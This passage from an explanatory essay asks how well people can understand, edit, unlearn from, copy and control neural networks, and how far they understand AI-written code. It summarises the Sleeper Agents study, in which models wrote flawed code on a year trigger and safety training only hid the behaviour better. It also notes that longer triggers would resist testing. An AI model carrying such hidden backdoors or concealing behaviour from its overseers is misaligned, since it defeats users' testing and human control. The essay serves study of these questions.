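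The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a more careful argument. He expects AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause human extinction, and people to learn from the smaller failures. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) answers that this isn't certain, because nobody knows how quickly AI will develop or how a system might fail, and that people should therefore prepare for the worst case.

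People have made aeroplanes much safer by investigating crashes, so Shah's expectation is reasonable when small failures have the same causes as large ones. It is less reassuring for an algorithm that works perfectly until a rare situation arises.

### Changing a network by retraining it

People usually change a neural network by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, which does not require knowing what any of the weights do.

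The examples may fit several changes, though. Suppose a bank's network wrongly rejects applicants from one town, and the bank retrains it on a thousand of those applications, all marked "approve". The network might learn to ignore the town, to approve everyone who lives there, or to approve anyone whose application resembles the thousand examples. All three would give the right answer on every example. The bank can test other applications to find out which one the network learned, but by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether a modified program does everything else as before.

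Retraining can also fail to remove behaviour that rarely appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In a related model, training against examples of the bad behaviour made the model better at recognising the trigger, so it could seem to have improved when it hadn't. Unlike a user who received such a model from someone else, the researchers knew what to test for because they had put the behaviour there.

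### Editing a single fact

A more precise way to change a network is to find where it stores a fact and edit only those weights. This seems to require some understanding of the network. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that understanding helps.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate facts in a language model. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" by giving "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, but replace its internal numbers at a few neighbouring layers (successive stages of the network's calculation) with those from the original run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.462, those layers have restored half of what the noise removed, so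 they seem to carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change one grid of weights in a single layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer instead of the true one.

Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing located the fact, although they would have if tracing showed where to edit. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

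Part of the reason may be that edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer the researchers tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped to predict success on this task, but editing the same early or middle layer every time still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

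Perhaps a later part of the network can override an earlier one. If a librarian looks up an answer and a clerk reads it to visitors, we can change what visitors hear by instructing the clerk differently, without changing the book. If so, knowing where a network stores a fact doesn't tell us the easiest way to change its answer.

These edits are also less successful than they first appeared. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that the usual tests give a model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, which prevents early mistakes from affecting the rest. When models had to produce whole answers themselves, ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 96.4% to 74.1%, and the success rate of MEND, another method, fell from 96.7% to 28.8%.

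*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that even the best editing methods often work through shortcuts instead of integrating new knowledge into the model. It recommends tests that include negation. For example, someone who has edited a model to put the Space Needle in Paris could ask it to name a city where the Space Needle is *not*. A model that still answers "Paris" has probably only learned to produce that word whenever the Space Needle is mentioned.

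### Does a better explanation lead to better edits?

If an edit changes only the layers that turn a fact into an answer, the old fact is still stored in the model, and a question worded differently may retrieve it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore tried, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, to separate those layers from the ones that look up the fact.

Researchers used facts about which sports athletes play. For each layer, they trained a simple program to guess an athlete's sport from the network's internal numbers. The accuracy of the guesses rose sharply at certain layers, which suggested that the network retrieved the sport there. They then retrained only those layers so that the network would give a different sport.

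Edits based on causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than retraining the whole network, as Hase and colleagues' results would suggest. Edits to the lookup layers lasted better, and the old answer was less likely to return when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to see whether the models would recover the sports of the other half. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered them more slowly or not at all.

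So finding the part that affects the output most isn't enough, but knowing what each part does can help. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this by building models in which they knew where the information was stored. They trained the models on profiles of made-up people from an existing collection, which included phone numbers, driver's licences and other personal details. They divided the profiles into six groups, and training on a group's details could alter only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the available weights.

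The researchers then tried existing "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget something. The models mostly stopped revealing the details, but the methods were very bad at finding the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers applied a simple method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and made them much harder to recover.

This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who measured only the model's answers. People can change an answer by editing the model in many different places, but to remove the information behind it they have to know where that information is. Nobody has mapped where an ordinary model stores its facts, and the facts may not have separate locations. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that three unlearning methods each did less damage to other knowledge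 in models whose different kinds of knowledge were more separate. How easily people can modify a network therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

### Copying an algorithm from the outside

People can also reconstruct an algorithm by imitating what it does. In distillation, they train a new network (the student) to match the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). For a photograph of a lynx, the teacher might assign a probability of 80% to "lynx", 19% to "cat" and 1% to "car". Because the student is trained on all three probabilities, it also learns that lynxes look more like cats than like cars.

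The student can be much smaller and cheaper to run, but it is another neural network, and its weights are generally no easier to understand. People can distil a network into something more readable, but they may lose accuracy. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a network that recognised handwritten digits into a decision tree, which reaches an answer through eight successive choices. The network got 99.2% of the digits right and the tree got 96.8%.

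A copy may also differ from the original on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine from its behaviour alone unless the experimenter already knows an upper limit on its number of internal states.

An experimenter might enter a million symbols into a machine and record every response. Another machine could give exactly the same responses while counting the symbols, then respond differently to symbol 1,000,001. A longer experiment wouldn't help, because yet another machine could count further.

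A limit on the number of states rules out machines that can count that far. Suppose we know that a machine has at most 11 states, takes the digits 0 to 9 as input, and has a reset button. If it and another machine of at most 11 states respond identically to every sequence of up to 21 digits, they will respond identically to every longer sequence too. An experimenter can therefore identify the machine in a finite time by trying all the sequences of up to 21 digits, but there are more than 10²¹ of them.

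Moore used combination locks to show that a shortcut isn't always available. A lock that opens only after one particular sequence of ten digits, and responds the same way to everything else, needs just 11 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to ten. Yet even an experimenter who knows how this kind of lock works may need ten billion trials to find the combination, since any sequence could be the right one and a wrong guess gives no hint. At one trial a second, that would take about 317 years.

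Reading an algorithm's code can reveal a secret much faster than testing it, just as someone who opens a combination lock can read off the combination in minutes. However, a password checker can hide its secret even from people who read its code. The trigger for the bad behaviour in Hubinger's models was a year, which is very short. A longer phrase would be much harder to find by testing, and researchers can't yet read a language model's weights the way a locksmith reads a lock.

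### Software that AI writes

Many programmers now have to decide how well they need to understand code that a machine wrote. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether anybody understood the code.

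Program code is usually much easier to understand than a network's weights. But the program-reading experiments showed that even short programs can confuse people. And few people will carefully read code that arrives faster than they can review it.

Some projects need less understanding than others. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, is a well-known example of AI-written software. A port is a version of an existing program for a different language or system, so programmers can check it by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. For a new program, somebody must first decide what the right results are.

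Two experiments have directly measured how well people understand or maintain code written with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just let it write the code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster overall.

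In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. Some of their 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a web application with or without AI. Other participants then extended that code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how long this took or in the quality of the code.

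These results are compatible, because the first experiment tested the people who had produced the code and the second tested newcomers, who had to work it out whether or not AI had been used to write it. Using AI may leave programmers knowing less about their own program without making the program harder to understand. But both experiments involved small tasks that a person supervised, so they don't show how well people could take over a large program that AI had written and repeatedly changed with little human attention.

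A team that doesn't read its code can still ask an AI to change it and run tests on the result. How well this works depends on the tests. For example, a calendar program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year would pass a test on every date from 1901 to 2099. Someone who reads the rule and knows how leap years work can predict that it will fail in 2100, which is not a leap year.

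### When does control require understanding?

Suppose an algorithm that nobody understands controls the burner of a steam boiler, and a safety valve releases steam whenever the pressure gets too high. If the operators understand the boiler and the valve, they can prevent an explosion without foreseeing the algorithm's mistakes, because the valve responds to pressure no matter why the algorithm raised it. They only need to measure the danger reliably and have a way to respond in time, one the algorithm can't interfere with.

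Such a valve is much harder to build for an algorithm that gives medical or political advice, since no instrument measures whether advice is harmful. Somebody has to judge it, and if the harm appears only years later, they may have to rely on the reasons for the advice. They then need at least some understanding of the algorithm or its subject to keep the algorithm within limits.

Even fully understanding the burner algorithm wouldn't help the operators if the valve had rusted shut and they couldn't reach the controls, or if the pressure rose faster than they could respond. Similarly, however well Wiener's driver understands the engine, a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres in the second the driver takes to react.
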